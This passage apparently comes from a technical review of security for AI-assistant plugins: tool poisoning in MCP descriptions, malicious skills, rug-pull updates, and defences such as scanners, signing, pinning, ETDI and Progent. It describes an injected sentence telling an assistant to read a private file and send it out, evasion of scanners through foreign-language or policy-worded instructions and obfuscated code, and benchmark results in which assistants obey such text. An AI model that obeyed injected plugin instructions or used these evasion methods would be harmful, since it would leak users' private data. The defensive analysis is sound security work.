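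Even a well-known publisher can turn out to be malicious. MolTrust's *Hermes Agent's skill trust model is a four-repo allowlist* (2026) cites xz-utils, a common set of compression programs. Someone using the name Jia Tan did legitimate work on it for about three years, became a co-maintainer, and then added a backdoor. MolTrust sells an identity system for AI agents, but it concedes that a verified identity can't make a publisher safe. With verified identities, though, an attacker can't easily start again under a new name, and users know whose other plugins to remove.

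To sign a plugin, the publisher computes a hash (a short fingerprint of the files) and combines it with a private key. The framework checks the result with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed a single character. The framework must already know whose key it is, because an attacker can sign with a key of their own. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) compares trusting a signed skill with assuming that a signed program contains no malware. If the weather plugin's author wrote the extra sentence before signing, the check still passes, because it only detects changes made after signing.

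A signature also doesn't show which source code a package came from. A build service can show this by signing a record of how it made the package. *Security*, a comparison of four assistant frameworks, describes how Hermes Agent, an assistant from Nous Research, checks a command scanner it downloads. Hermes always compares the file's hash with the published one. If the user has the verification program cosign, Hermes also confirms that the signature came from the scanner project's release process on GitHub. An attacker would then have to compromise that process or GitHub's identity service, which is harder than stealing a key.

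Users can't inspect the code of a server that runs only on the publisher's computers, since they see only what it returns. Inspecting the code wouldn't expose the weather plugin either, because that plugin's code is harmless.

Plugin names also need checking. Pydantic AI refuses to load two tools with the same name. Hermes instead ranks the folders that skills come from. According to Nous Research's *Skills System*, if two folders contain a skill with the same name, Hermes uses the one from the higher-ranked folder and logs a warning about the other. A project's own skills rank highest, so once the user agrees to trust a project, its `deploy` skill replaces the user's. Neither rule catches a copy under a different name. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that attackers had cloned existing skills and later added code to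 steal credentials. One family of these skills reached 1.7 million downloads.

### Scanning the descriptions

Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner to test how much a simple text check could achieve. When a plugin is first loaded, the scanner applies three fixed rules to each tool description, without using a language model. The rules check for instruction patterns (such as a command followed by a tool name or web address), encoded text, and length over 500 characters. The researchers ran the scanner on their 45 attack scenarios and on 125 harmless descriptions from ten MCP servers.

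| Rule | Attack scenarios rejected | Harmless descriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction patterns | 20 of 45 | 6 of 125 |
| Encoded text | 0 of 45 | 1 of 125 |
| More than 500 characters | 2 of 45 | 3 of 125 |
| Any of the three | 20 of 45 (44.4%) | 9 of 125 (7.2%) |

The first rule did all the useful work. The other two added three false alarms and caught no further attacks.

Some of the 25 missed attacks could not be found in the description because the instruction arrived elsewhere, such as in a tool result. Others worded the instruction as a statement of policy, wrote it in another language, built it around a file path or hid it in invisible characters. The invisible-character attack never succeeded against any model, so missing it did little harm. Missing the foreign-language attacks matters much more, because instructions in Chinese or German that posed as compliance requirements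 succeeded 66.0% of the time, about three times the overall rate.

Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that mentioned another tool on the same server, for example to recommend it as a replacement. Legitimate documentation often directs the model to another tool, but so does the weather attack, so a rule that checks only the form of the sentence will confuse the two.

A false-alarm rate of 7.2% may sound low, but it becomes a problem when most plugins are harmless. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 plugins are malicious and that each plugin has one description. At the measured rates, the scanner would flag about 44 of the malicious plugins and 713 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The share of alarms that were real would be

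44 ÷ (44 + 713) ≈ 5.8%

or about one in seventeen. The 1% is only an illustration, and real attackers may not use the same mix of wordings as the 45 scenarios. But a user who saw sixteen false alarms for every real one would probably stop reading them.

A language model can judge a text's meaning as well as its form. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) describes a scanner that combines fixed rules with several language-model judges and covers eight categories of threat. Such a judge could recognise an instruction written in German or disguised as policy, and could tell a quotation from a command. Agent Trust Hub's *Security Audit* (2026) had to make that last distinction for a skill whose documentation lists common injection phrases as examples of what a scanner should block, and it rated the skill safe. But an attacker can learn to get text past such a judge,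 as happened in the browser tests by Lee and colleagues.

Scanners can also disagree about the same plugin. On 29 April 2026, two services audited one skill on the skills.sh registry. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *hermes-agent* (2026) gave it a fail and a high risk level, while Snyk's *hermes-agent* (2026) gave it a warning and a medium level. Both mentioned an installation command that downloads a script and runs it immediately. A framework that blocks failures and allows warnings would admit or reject this skill depending on which service it used. A clean result also doesn't guarantee that a skill is safe. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports that a security company's harmless test skill passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and, by the company's count, reached 26,000 agents.

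### Declared and actual abilities

A reviewer can check whether a plugin does more than its stated purpose requires, instead of looking for suspicious phrases. For an MCP server, that means comparing the functions in its code with the tools it offers. Skills are harder to check this way. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026), reporting research by the security company Noma, explains that a skill's effect depends on the conversation around it, so nobody can list its effects in advance as they can the functions in source code.

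Risky abilities alone are weak evidence that a plugin is malicious. Noma found that most widely used skills have at least one risky characteristic. Half of the MCP servers that can communicate with the outside world also take in untrusted content and have access to sensitive data, but a legitimate mail plugin needs all three abilities. A reviewer therefore needs a statement of what the plugin is supposed to do, which skills don't currently have to provide.

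Metere proposes a standard vocabulary for such statements, made up of nine basic abilities that include reading files in a given folder, contacting a given internet host, deleting or overwriting files, and making payments. The weather plugin would declare only that it contacts the weather service's host, and its code would match that declaration exactly. The extra sentence would not match, because it is an instruction to read a private file and send its contents to a different address. A reviewer who compared the description with the declaration could notice this however the author had worded the sentence, but a fixed rule couldn't make the comparison because it requires understanding the text.

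### A trust level for each skill

The framework then has to turn these results into a decision. In Metere's trust schema, a skill consists of its content, a manifest and a signature covering both. The manifest lists the skill's signer, version, declared abilities, sensitivity and verification level. The verification level determines how often the framework must ask the user for permission.

| Verification level | What it means | When the framework asks about an irreversible action |
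|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nobody has vouched for the skill's behaviour | Every time |
| Declared | An authorised signer has examined the skill and vouches that it stays within its declared abilities | When the action is outside the declared abilities |
| Tested | The skill has also passed a test with hostile agents | As for declared, with continuous checks of the log |
| Formal | A tool has also proved that the skill stays within its declared abilities | As for tested |

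Every skill starts as unverified, even if it has a valid signature. Metere argues that if the framework asks about every irreversible action by every skill, users will approve requests without reading them. Checking some skills in advance leaves fewer requests, which users are more likely to read. The formal level is an aspiration for now.

The framework goes through seven loading steps at startup, before it reads any outside text:

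1. It parses the manifest and rejects missing or unknown fields.
2. It looks up the signer in a fixed list of trusted keys.
3. It verifies the signature.
4. It checks that the signer may approve skills of this sensitivity.
5. It checks that the user may load them.
6. It checks that the signer has the authority to grant the claimed verification level.
7. It registers the declared abilities with the code that will later allow or block actions.

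If any step fails, the framework doesn't load the skill. The sixth step prevents the weather plugin's author from simply writing "tested" in the manifest.

Metere describes the schema inconsistently, saying in one place that the framework denies any ability the manifest doesn't declare and in another that it may ask the user. The tested level also shows less than its name suggests. In the test, hostile agents try to damage a set of files, and a program checks that every change to the files matches an approved action in the log and that every approved action in the log matches a change. This confirms that the log is accurate, but Metere acknowledges that it wouldn't detect harmful content written to an approved file, or private data leaving through a channel that the log doesn't cover. The check made no errors in 27,000 simulated runs, but the planted faults were the four kinds it was designed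 to catch. Metere's company, Enclawed, has the same name as the software that implements the schema.

### Hermes Agent's install policy

Hermes already uses a simpler version of this idea. When a user installs a skill from outside, Hermes quarantines it, scans it with fixed rules, and combines the verdict with a trust level based on the skill's source. Nous Research lists four levels in its documentation: skills that ship with Hermes, official optional skills (which get the same trust as those that ship with Hermes), skills from trusted repositories, and community skills, which include everything else. In the full policy, which MolTrust quotes from the program's code, the fourth row is for skills that the assistant writes itself.

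| Source of the skill | Verdict: safe | Verdict: caution | Verdict: dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships with Hermes | Install | Install | Install |
| Trusted repository | Install | Install | Block |
| Community | Install | Block | Block |
| Written by the assistant | Install | Install | Ask |

The documentation doesn't include this table, but its rules for outside skills agree with it. It adds that users can override a caution block on a community skill with `--force`, but can't override a dangerous verdict. The trusted repositories belong to OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and NVIDIA. MolTrust objects that a publisher with a year of good work has the same standing as an account created five minutes ago, since only Hermes maintainers can add a repository to the trusted list.

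This policy applies to skills, so suppose the weather plugin's author repackages the plugin as a skill, with the extra sentence in SKILL.md, and publishes it in a new repository. That makes it a community skill, and the result depends on the scan:

- If the scanner recognises an instruction to read and send a private file, it returns "dangerous". Hermes blocks the skill, and the user can't override the block.
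- If the scanner finds something only mildly suspicious, it returns "caution". Hermes blocks the skill unless the user forces the installation. From a trusted repository, the same skill would install without an override.
- If the author has worded the sentence as an ordinary company policy and the scanner finds nothing, it returns "safe", and Hermes installs the skill.

The source therefore matters only when the scanner has found something. A skill with a safe verdict is installed regardless of who wrote it, and a community skill is treated differently from one in a trusted repository only when the verdict is "caution". The policy thus depends heavily on the scanner. Adversa AI's *Hermes Agent Security Risks* reports that the scanner found nothing in a malicious skill and that a flaw let files escape the quarantine folder. Adversa AI is a security vendor, but the results of Shaikh and Montaruli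 would lead us to expect its first finding from a scanner that uses fixed rules.

The row for skills written by the assistant has no effect by default, because Hermes scans those skills only if the user turns the check on. An assistant that has obeyed an injected instruction could save it in a new skill without any scan. Nous Research provides a separate setting that lets users mark an MCP server as untrusted, and Hermes then asks before running that server's write operations. This setting wouldn't stop the original weather attack, which uses another server's tools.

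### How much gets through

OX Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, including MCP servers, skills and packages from two older software registries, npm and PyPI. OX could identify an owner for 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages, Infosecurity Magazine reports. The code for 67% of the servers ran on the publisher's own infrastructure, where nobody else could verify it. And 82% were malicious in the first version OX observed.

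The 82% must refer only to the servers that OX flagged, because otherwise most of the MCP ecosystem would be malicious. The 70% and 67% may also describe flagged servers, since the study tracked suspicious components. If so, they don't show how many ordinary servers have a known owner. If 82% of flagged servers were malicious from the start, a check at admission could have caught most of them, but a check for later changes would have had no clean version to compare them with.

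OX found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of flagged MCP servers, and code that runs during installation or loading in 16%. For flagged skills, the figures were 26% and 0%. A malware scanner that looks only at code would have missed many of the malicious skills, since 44% contained instructions to send data out.

A scan by Snyk, which also sells security products, gives a better idea of how common malicious skills are. It covered 3,984 skills from the ClawHub marketplace and found at least one critical issue in 534 (13.4%). Snyk's human reviewers confirmed malicious instructions in 76 (1.9%). At least 458 of the skills with a critical issue were not confirmed as malicious, so here too a reviewer has to go through many alarms to find the real attacks.

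Marketplaces could catch some of these plugins before users see them, but few seem to try. OX Security submitted a malicious MCP server to 11 marketplaces. Nine accepted it without review, and only GitHub's registry blocked it.

### Who should do the checking

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all of them.

| Recipient | Subject of the report | Reason for rejection |
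|---|---|---|
| Developers of the MCP software kit | Tools that change after approval | The host (the application the user works with) should review tool calls |
| LangChain | Authenticity of data from servers | The library passes on what the server sends and is the wrong place for validation |
| LangChain | Missing validation of tool inputs | The software works as intended |
| Microsoft, for AutoGen | Changes to a tool's definition | The attacker must already control the server, and AutoGen's documentation describes servers as trusted |
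| deepset, for Haystack | Tool poisoning | Trusting a configured server is expected behaviour, and users should vet servers |

Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that every layer passes responsibility to another. Their evidence falls slightly short of that conclusion. Of the five reports, they classify only the Haystack one as tool poisoning, and the other four concern related problems. They also say that LangChain leaves validation to model providers, but the replies they quote don't name anyone. deepset did agree to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation.

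The vendors have a reasonable case. A library like LangChain is a component of other people's applications, and its vendor doesn't know what the users of those applications have authorised, such as whether a company wants its presentations backed up to a central server. A built-in scanner that misses 25 of 45 attacks could give users false confidence, and one that flags 7.2% of harmless descriptions would break working applications. Developers already have to decide which outside code to trust, and MCP servers are another dependency they have to assess.

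This position is weak because it relies on checks that the other parties often don't make. The kit's developers rely on the host, but *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found that hosts have no way to verify the model's output before acting on it. deepset relies on users, who often can't see what they're supposed to vet. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, tested seven MCP clients and found that five did no static validation of tool descriptions. Users typically don't see the full description when a tool runs. Claude Desktop and Cline do show every input in their approval windows, but users have to scroll sideways to read long values, so stolen data can be out of view.

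Microsoft also treats trust as all or nothing, but a user who accepts that a plugin may return a false forecast has not agreed to let it give the assistant instructions about private files.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification doesn't settle the dispute. Shaikh and Montaruli quote it as leaving security to each implementation, though they cite the first version, from 2024. Huang and colleagues likewise find no requirement for clients to validate what servers send. The latest version has one compulsory rule about plugin text, which covers annotations. The rule doesn't explain how a client should decide which servers to trust, and it seems to have little effect in practice. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, instructions hidden in annotations succeeded in 50 of 206 valid trials (24.3%). Tool-poisoning attacks, which mostly used descriptions and so fell outside the rule, succeeded 27.2%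 of the time. The US National Security Agency has also published security guidance for MCP, which Shaikh and Montaruli describe as a deployment warning. Such a warning is addressed to organisations that use MCP and doesn't oblige a framework to check anything.

A similar dispute arose over how MCP handles servers on the user's own computer. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports OX Security's claim that a flaw there lets attackers run any command on an affected system. According to OX, Anthropic, LangChain and the makers of FastMCP, another MCP toolkit, all replied that the behaviour was by design.

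A framework can refuse duplicate names, verify a signature, record a hash of each description and show the user the full text before admission, all without judging what the text means. Shaikh and Montaruli note that the frameworks they tested request the tool list at most once per session, so these checks would cause almost no delay. The vendors' objection to content scanning doesn't apply to them, and the framework is well placed to make them because every description passes through it. A marketplace or the user's employer is better placed to decide whether a publisher deserves trust, because that takes more information than a framework has.

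## Keeping trust valid when a plugin changes

Admission checks examine a plugin as it is on the day the user installs it. The publisher can later rewrite the description, release new code or change the service behind it, and the assistant will usually keep using the plugin with the permissions the user gave the earlier version. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, surveyed 39 papers and traced several separate lines of research to the same flaw: "authorization is checked once and trusted forever". In the tests by Lazer and colleagues, an attacker exploited this flaw within moments by redirecting an approved link, but a plugin's publisher can also exploit it months after installation. Security researchers call this a rug pull when the publisher does it deliberately.

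### What can change, and what the model sees

Shen and colleagues list several ways a plugin can become unsafe after approval, including a swapped description, altered code, a compromised dependency and a new server address. A model's resistance to injected instructions can help only against changes the model reads.

| What changes | Does the model read the change? | What could detect it |
|---|---|---|
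| The tool's description or input fields | Yes, at the next listing | A hash of the description and schema |
| The text of tool results | Yes, after a call | Not a hash, because honest results vary too |
| Plugin code on the user's computer | No | A hash of the installed files |
| A library the plugin depends on | No | A hash of every installed library |
| Code on the publisher's server | No | Not a hash, because the user doesn't have the code |
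| The server's address | No | A comparison with the approved address |

Honest plugins change often, so a change is weak evidence of an attack. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the public MCP registry. Of these, 51.1% had changed their registry description, packages or remote address. In 370 cases (4.2%), the address had moved to a different host while the server's name stayed the same. Kraishan thinks most of these were routine moves, but neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a move from a takeover. The registry doesn't record tool descriptions. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) tracked individual tools and found that later versions had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%.

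### Pinning the description

Pinning ties the user's approval to the exact text they approved. Shaikh and Montaruli found that none of their 12 setups compared a tool's description with an earlier one, and they outlined the missing check. A full version has five steps:

1. When the user approves a tool, the framework puts its name, description and input schema (the list of input fields, with their types and descriptions) into a standard format, computes a hash and saves it.
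2. Each time the server lists its tools again, the framework computes the hash in the same way, before the model reads any of the text.
3. If the two hashes match, the framework loads the tool.
4. If they differ, the framework suspends the tool, keeps the new text out of the context and shows the user what has changed since the last approval.
5. If the user accepts the change, the framework saves the new hash. Otherwise the tool stays suspended.

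The framework has to keep the hash between sessions, since the frameworks in that study request the tool list at most once per session. Descriptions also have to be put into the standard format before they are hashed. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, at first got 34 false alarms from 781 registry descriptions because one program stripped leading and trailing spaces before hashing and the other did not.

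Suppose the weather plugin is honest when the user approves it, and six weeks later its author adds the sentence about the private file. At the next listing the hashes differ, so the framework suspends `get_weather` and shows the user the new sentence. The model never reads it. Pinning works less well in other cases:

- If the author adds a harmless note about airport codes, the hashes differ as well, and the user has to approve that too.
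- If the extra sentence was there from the start, the hashes match, and the framework keeps loading it.
- If the server puts an instruction in a forecast, the description hasn't changed, so the hashes match.
- If the plugin runs on the user's computer and an update makes its code read the private file directly, the hashes match again.

A hash reliably detects changes to text, but Shaikh and Montaruli did not test this check, and its value depends on whether users read what the framework shows them. Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit outside the 12 setups, already has part of the check. The copy of its code on Socket hashes tool descriptions and mentions rug pulls in a comment. Vercel's *Generate static AI SDK tools from MCP servers with mcp-to-ai-sdk* describes a stricter option, in which a program generates fixed tool definitions for developers to use. Vercel points out that unexpected changes to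 a tool's text can cause security, cost and quality problems even when the server isn't malicious.

### Signed versions and access rules

Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, proposed adding signatures and version numbers to this kind of check. Under their Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), the publisher signs a definition containing the tool's name, description, schema, version and required permissions. Any change requires a new signed version. The client then decides as follows:

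| What the client receives | What it does |
|---|---|
| An invalid signature | Rejects the tool |
| The approved version with the same hash | Accepts the tool |
| The approved version number with a different hash | Logs possible tampering and asks the user |
| A newer version | Asks the user |
| An older version | Logs a warning and follows a local policy |

The signature protects against someone who takes over the server but doesn't have the publisher's key. With plain pinning, that attacker could send a new description and hope the user accepts it, whereas an ETDI client would reject it without asking the user. A dishonest publisher can still sign a malicious version, so the user has to decide whether to accept it.

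ETDI also tries to cover code that the user can't see. A tool's definition can include a hash of the service's API contract, which formally describes the requests the service accepts and the answers it returns. But the code can change while the contract stays the same. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper tool that later starts searching the user's documents for financial files and uploading them. If the tool still accepts the same requests and returns the same wallpapers, the contract hash doesn't change.

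Under the proposal's access rules, a policy engine permits or denies each call based on the tool's identity, the action, the resource and the circumstances. Other rules restrict which other tools a tool may call. In the weather attack, the assistant reads the private file before the weather tool has run, so a rule about what the weather tool may call would not apply.

The evidence for ETDI is thin. Bhatt and colleagues published code to show that developers can build it and argued that it would stop rug pulls, but they reported no tests with attacks or users. They acknowledge that it would slow calls, require publishers to manage keys, and help only if both publishers and clients adopted it.

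### Malicious updates that the model never reads

*Beyond Prompt Injection* (Kan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an update changes only a tool's code in seven frameworks: Gemini CLI, Codex CLI, Claude Code, DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode, Pi and Goose. The researchers first gave each framework a harmless tool, such as a text formatter. They then replaced it with a version that had the same name, description and input fields and still did its job, but also sent away fake credentials, placed an order through a test service or overwrote a file, none of which the user had requested.

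The attack succeeded in 97.6% of tasks, and the assistant completed 95.9% of the legitimate ones. Averaging the results in the published tables over 42 combinations of framework, model and attack goal gives the same two figures. With the language model GLM-5.3-Flash alone, the attack succeeded almost 100% of the time, and the assistant completed 99.6% of the legitimate tasks.

These rates are much higher than those for injected instructions because the attack doesn't depend on the model following a malicious instruction. The user wants the text tidied, the model correctly calls the tool, and the tool's code carries out the attack. In one group of failures the researchers traced, the model had passed malformed input, so neither the legitimate task nor the attack ran. The 97.6% therefore doesn't measure how well the assistants judge plugins.

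The researchers installed the updates themselves, using each framework's normal way of reloading tools. The study shows what happens after a framework adopts a malicious update, but doesn't measure how often this happens in practice. When a framework required permission for a call, the test program granted it, as a user who wanted the text tidied probably would. The permission prompt didn't indicate that the code had changed.

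The researchers added a code reviewer that checked tools only at admission. When they submitted the malicious version at that stage, the reviewer kept it out in all 105 test rounds. The same code got in as an update because nothing reviewed the tool again.

### How well checks on updates worked

Kan and colleagues then tested checks at the time of the update.

| Check | Malicious updates stopped or flagged | Legitimate updates stopped or flagged |
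|---|---|---|
| File similarity, strict limit | 3 of 3 | 22 of 40 |
| File similarity, loose limit | 1 of 3 | 0 of 40 |
| Review by a language model, readable code | 98.3% | 0 of 100 |
| Review by a language model, obfuscated code | 6.7% | 7 of 100, and 2 undecided |
| Runtime audit | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Runtime audit, update that stays inactive during the audit | 0 of 10 | Not tested |

An exact hash of the code would block every malicious update, but it would also block every legitimate one until somebody approved it. The researchers tried a looser check that accepts an update if the new file is similar enough to the old one. This failed because two of the three malicious updates changed the file less than any of the 20 legitimate updates that added a feature, so no similarity threshold could separate the two groups.

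The language model reviewed readable code well but mostly let through obfuscated code, which a program has scrambled to make it hard to understand. The attack then succeeded in 85.0% of tasks. A framework can't simply reject all obfuscated code, because some publishers use obfuscation to protect their work. Two other scanners did no better at telling good updates from bad, because they reacted to the form of the code rather than to what it did. SkillFortify rejected every readable package and admitted every obfuscated one, whether malicious or legitimate, and SkillSpector did the reverse.

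A runtime audit runs the updated tool in isolation and observes its behaviour, so obfuscation doesn't help the attacker. It made no errors in the basic test, which covered one framework and one model. But it can only catch behaviour that occurs during the audit. One malicious update stayed inactive in the test environment, passed all 10 audits, and carried out its attack in all 10 ordinary runs. Audits of a long-document task averaged 113 seconds, compared with 18 seconds for an earlier code review. Model fees were under one cent for either.

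Kan and colleagues conclude that approval should apply to the exact code someone examined and lapse when that code changes. Since approved code can still be malicious, they recommend restricting what it can do when it runs, for example with a sandbox.

### One model, opposite reactions to new instructions

The study also tested updates that the model could see. These added instructions to the tool's description for the model to make an extra call that carried out the unwanted operation. Each of the seven frameworks ran GLM-5.3-Flash on 300 planned tasks. The counts below are sums of the published results for the three attack goals.

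| Framework | Tasks in which the assistant performed the added operation |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | 297 of 300 |
| Pi | 98 of 300 |
| Goose | 80 of 300 |
| Codex CLI | 60 of 300 |
| Gemini CLI | 45 of 300 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 40 of 300 |
| OpenCode | 0 of 300 |

The results in the middle of the table are less precise than they look. The researchers ran the tasks in rounds of 20, and the assistant often performed the operation in every task of one round and in no task of the other rounds, so the 15 rounds per framework are a better guide to the sample size than the 300 tasks. The difference between Claude Code and OpenCode is still far too consistent to be chance, because Claude Code performed the operation in all 15 rounds and OpenCode in none.

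Both frameworks' tool lists contained the new instructions, so OpenCode did not protect its user by removing them. Kan and colleagues suggest that each framework's prompts and way of organising work affect whether the model treats such instructions as part of the tool's normal procedure. If they are right, the wording of a system prompt can determine whether an assistant obeys a malicious plugin. But the researchers did not swap the prompts between frameworks, and the frameworks differed in other ways, including which built-in tools they offered.

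The effect also depends on the model, and a prompt that works well with one model may make another follow instructions too readily. For the goal of stealing credentials, Claude Code's rate was 100% with GLM-5.3-Flash and 49% with Qwen-3.8-27B. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it was 29% with thinking mode off and 0% with it on. OpenCode's rate was 0% every time. The study didn't test Anthropic's models, which Claude Code's prompts were presumably written for, so the result doesn't show that Claude Code is unsafe in ordinary use. In the tests by Chen, Liu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 mostly resisted indirect attacks better in Claude Code than in OpenClaw.

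OpenCode's score of zero doesn't prove good trust calibration either. Nobody tested whether it would follow an honest new instruction, such as a note that the location field now needs a country code. And when the update changed only the code, attacks on OpenCode succeeded in nearly every task, as they did in the other six frameworks.

### The cost of asking again

If a framework sends approval requests too often, users stop reading them. In Bharti's figures, 3.3% of servers changed their registry description over 30 days. At that rate, someone with ten servers would get roughly one request every three months. But a registry description is a summary of at most 100 characters, and one server can offer many tools, each with its own text. The figures from *MCPEvol-Bench* suggest that tool definitions change considerably more often.

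A marketplace or an employer could review changes for many users at once, and the framework could accept any definition whose hash they had approved. Across the registry of about 19,000 servers, Bharti counted 39 changed descriptions a day. A small team could read that many, though they would also have to read changes to tool descriptions. Reviewers would need to check each change as it happened, because rechecking only the 5% of servers with the most past changes would have caught about a fifth of the description changes among servers already in the registry and none among servers added later.

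Waiting for approval also delays security fixes. A user who pins a plugin's code keeps its known flaws until somebody approves the repaired version. Pinning only the version number still delays fixes, and it doesn't prevent unapproved changes, because the same version can behave differently after a reinstall. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found this in three tools whose publisher had allowed a range of versions for a library the tools depended on.

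For a plugin that runs on the publisher's server, a framework can pin the description and the address but not the code. ProbeID checks the plugin's behaviour instead. At approval, it records the tool's answers to a set of test inputs. Later, it sends some of those inputs again and compares the answers. Over eleven weeks, 7 of 59 real tools gave different answers even though their version numbers hadn't changed. None of the changes looked malicious, and three were ordinary content updates to weather tools, so this method flags honest plugins too.

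Replaced tools returned wrong values to the assistant in 15 of 16 test tasks without the check and in 9 with it. The remaining errors came from two tools whose test inputs didn't reveal the change. A full check can take up to 512 calls per tool and is safe only for tools that change nothing or run in a sandbox. ProbeID also can't detect a side effect that leaves the answers unchanged, which is how the malicious updates in the study by Kan and colleagues worked. For example, a remote weather service could return correct forecasts while passing every location it received to someone else, and the user's only protection would be to limit what the assistant sends it.

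## Limiting what a plugin can make the assistant do

Permissions limit the harm a plugin can do by restricting the assistant's actions. For example, a remote weather service can misuse the locations it receives, but not a private file that the assistant never sent. Code in the framework decides which actions are allowed, without anyone having to recognise a malicious sentence, publisher or update first, so a good permission still holds after an attacker has manipulated the model's output.

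*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes least privilege as giving each component only the access it needs. It also notes that an AI assistant typically has access to all its tools, whether or not the current task needs them. The weather attack depends on this, because the model can call the file-reading and web-posting tools even though a question about the weather in New York requires neither.

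A framework can restrict access in several ways, and each leaves a gap.

| Control | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities declared at installation | What the plugin's own code can do | The weather attack uses another server's tools |
| Tools chosen for each task | Which tools the model can call | Some tasks need both files and web access |
| Rules on a tool's inputs | Which file, address or amount a call can contain | Misuse of an allowed file or address |
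| Isolation between plugins | Whether one plugin's text can influence another plugin's tools | Tasks that combine plugins need exceptions |
| Sandbox | Which files and addresses a program can reach | Outside services that the user connected on purpose |
| User approval | Any action the user refuses | The user may approve a harmful action |

Isolation would change the weather attack the most. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier design, IsolateGPT, which runs each application separately and asks the user before one communicates with another. If the weather plugin's description went only to a model whose sole tool was `get_weather`, the extra sentence could still mislead that model, but the model could not read the file. However, a user who wanted the forecast added to a calendar would have to approve the exchange.

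A sandbox would help less, because the harmful calls use tools the user wants the assistant to have. NemoClaw's sandbox made no measurable difference in tests by Wei and colleagues.

### A small policy for a weather question

Suppose the user asks about the weather in New York, and the framework enforces three rules until it has answered:

1. Allow `get_weather` if the location is "New York".
2. Block every other tool call.
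3. If the plugin runs on the user's computer, keep it in a sandbox that can reach only the plugin's own folder and the weather service's address.

| Step or variant of the attack | Blocked? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The extra sentence enters the context | No | The rules cover actions, not text |
| The model decides to read the private file | No | The rules don't affect what the model wants to do |
| The model calls the file-reading tool | Yes | Rule 2 |
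| The model calls the web-posting tool | Yes | Rule 2 |
| The model puts private data in the location field | Yes | Rule 1 |
| An update makes the plugin's code read the file directly | Yes, if the sandbox works | Rule 3; there is no tool call for the other rules to check |
| The plugin returns a false forecast | No | Returning forecasts is the plugin's job |
| The weather service sells the user's location | No | This happens on the publisher's computers |

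The next request may be harder to protect. The user asks the assistant to read some travel notes and post an itinerary on a blog, while the extra sentence is still in the context. The policy has to allow file reading and web posting. If it allows any file and any address, the original attack works again, but if it allows only the notes and the blog's address, the assistant can't read the private file. Even the narrower policy would let the model copy something embarrassing from the notes into the blog post.

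### Letting a model write the rules

Few users would write such rules for every request. Shi and colleagues built Progent, which has a language model write them and ordinary code enforce them:

1. The model reads the user's request and the list of available tools, then writes rules about which tools the assistant may call and with what inputs.
2. Before each call, the code checks the rules that forbid actions, then those that allow them. It blocks any call that no rule allows.
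3. After a tool returns new information, the model can propose a changed policy.
4. An SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions, compares the new policy with the old one.

If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ is a narrowing when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent applies a narrowing automatically. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval.

In the researchers' example, a user asks the assistant to carry out the tasks in an e-mail from Alice. At first, the policy allows only a search for that e-mail. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent e-mails to be posted on Slack, so the model proposes expanding the policy to allow reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the assistant has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy allows posting only to that recipient. One of the recent e-mails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.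 Sending mail would require another expansion, so the assistant can't forward the inbox without approval.

Both expansions started with text in an e-mail. The solver can show that a change grants new access, but the approver has to know that the user asked for Alice's tasks, not the stranger's.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o to run the assistant and write the rules. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) gives the utility figures from the revised version of that evaluation.

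| Measure on AgentDojo | No defence | Progent |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR) | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Utility without an attack | 79.4% | 76.3% |
| Utility under attack | 54.0% | 61.3% |

These results assume a careless approver, because the test program accepted every expansion. The solver's guarantee therefore contributed nothing to the 1.0% rate. Most of the protection came from the initial rules, which lowered the ASR to 2.5% without any later changes. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, the ASR was zero. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so the reviewer would have had few to read.

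GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones have less room for improvement. Progent reduced Claude Sonnet 4's rate from 6.8% to 0.5%. The researchers also added Progent to LangChain, the OpenAI Agents SDK and the coding assistant OpenHands, and the rate fell to around 1% in each. Most frameworks in the tests by Shaikh and Montaruli added almost no protection, but a framework can evidently protect a model well if it checks calls against a suitable policy.

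AgentDojo's attacks arrive in tool results, however, so the model had seen no injected text when it wrote the initial rules. A malicious plugin's description would be in the list of tools the model reads before writing them. If the model acted on the weather plugin's extra sentence, it might allow the file-reading tool from the start, and the solver would have no expansion to detect. A second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, gives some evidence of this risk. Progent reduced the attack success rate on that benchmark from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of useful tools.

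Progent lets a user or an employer set fixed rules that the model's policy can't override, such as one forbidding access to a folder of private files. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that no such rule can stop an attack that uses only the actions the task needs, such as one that steers the assistant towards the attacker's product when the user is choosing between several.

### Actions that the approval settings never covered

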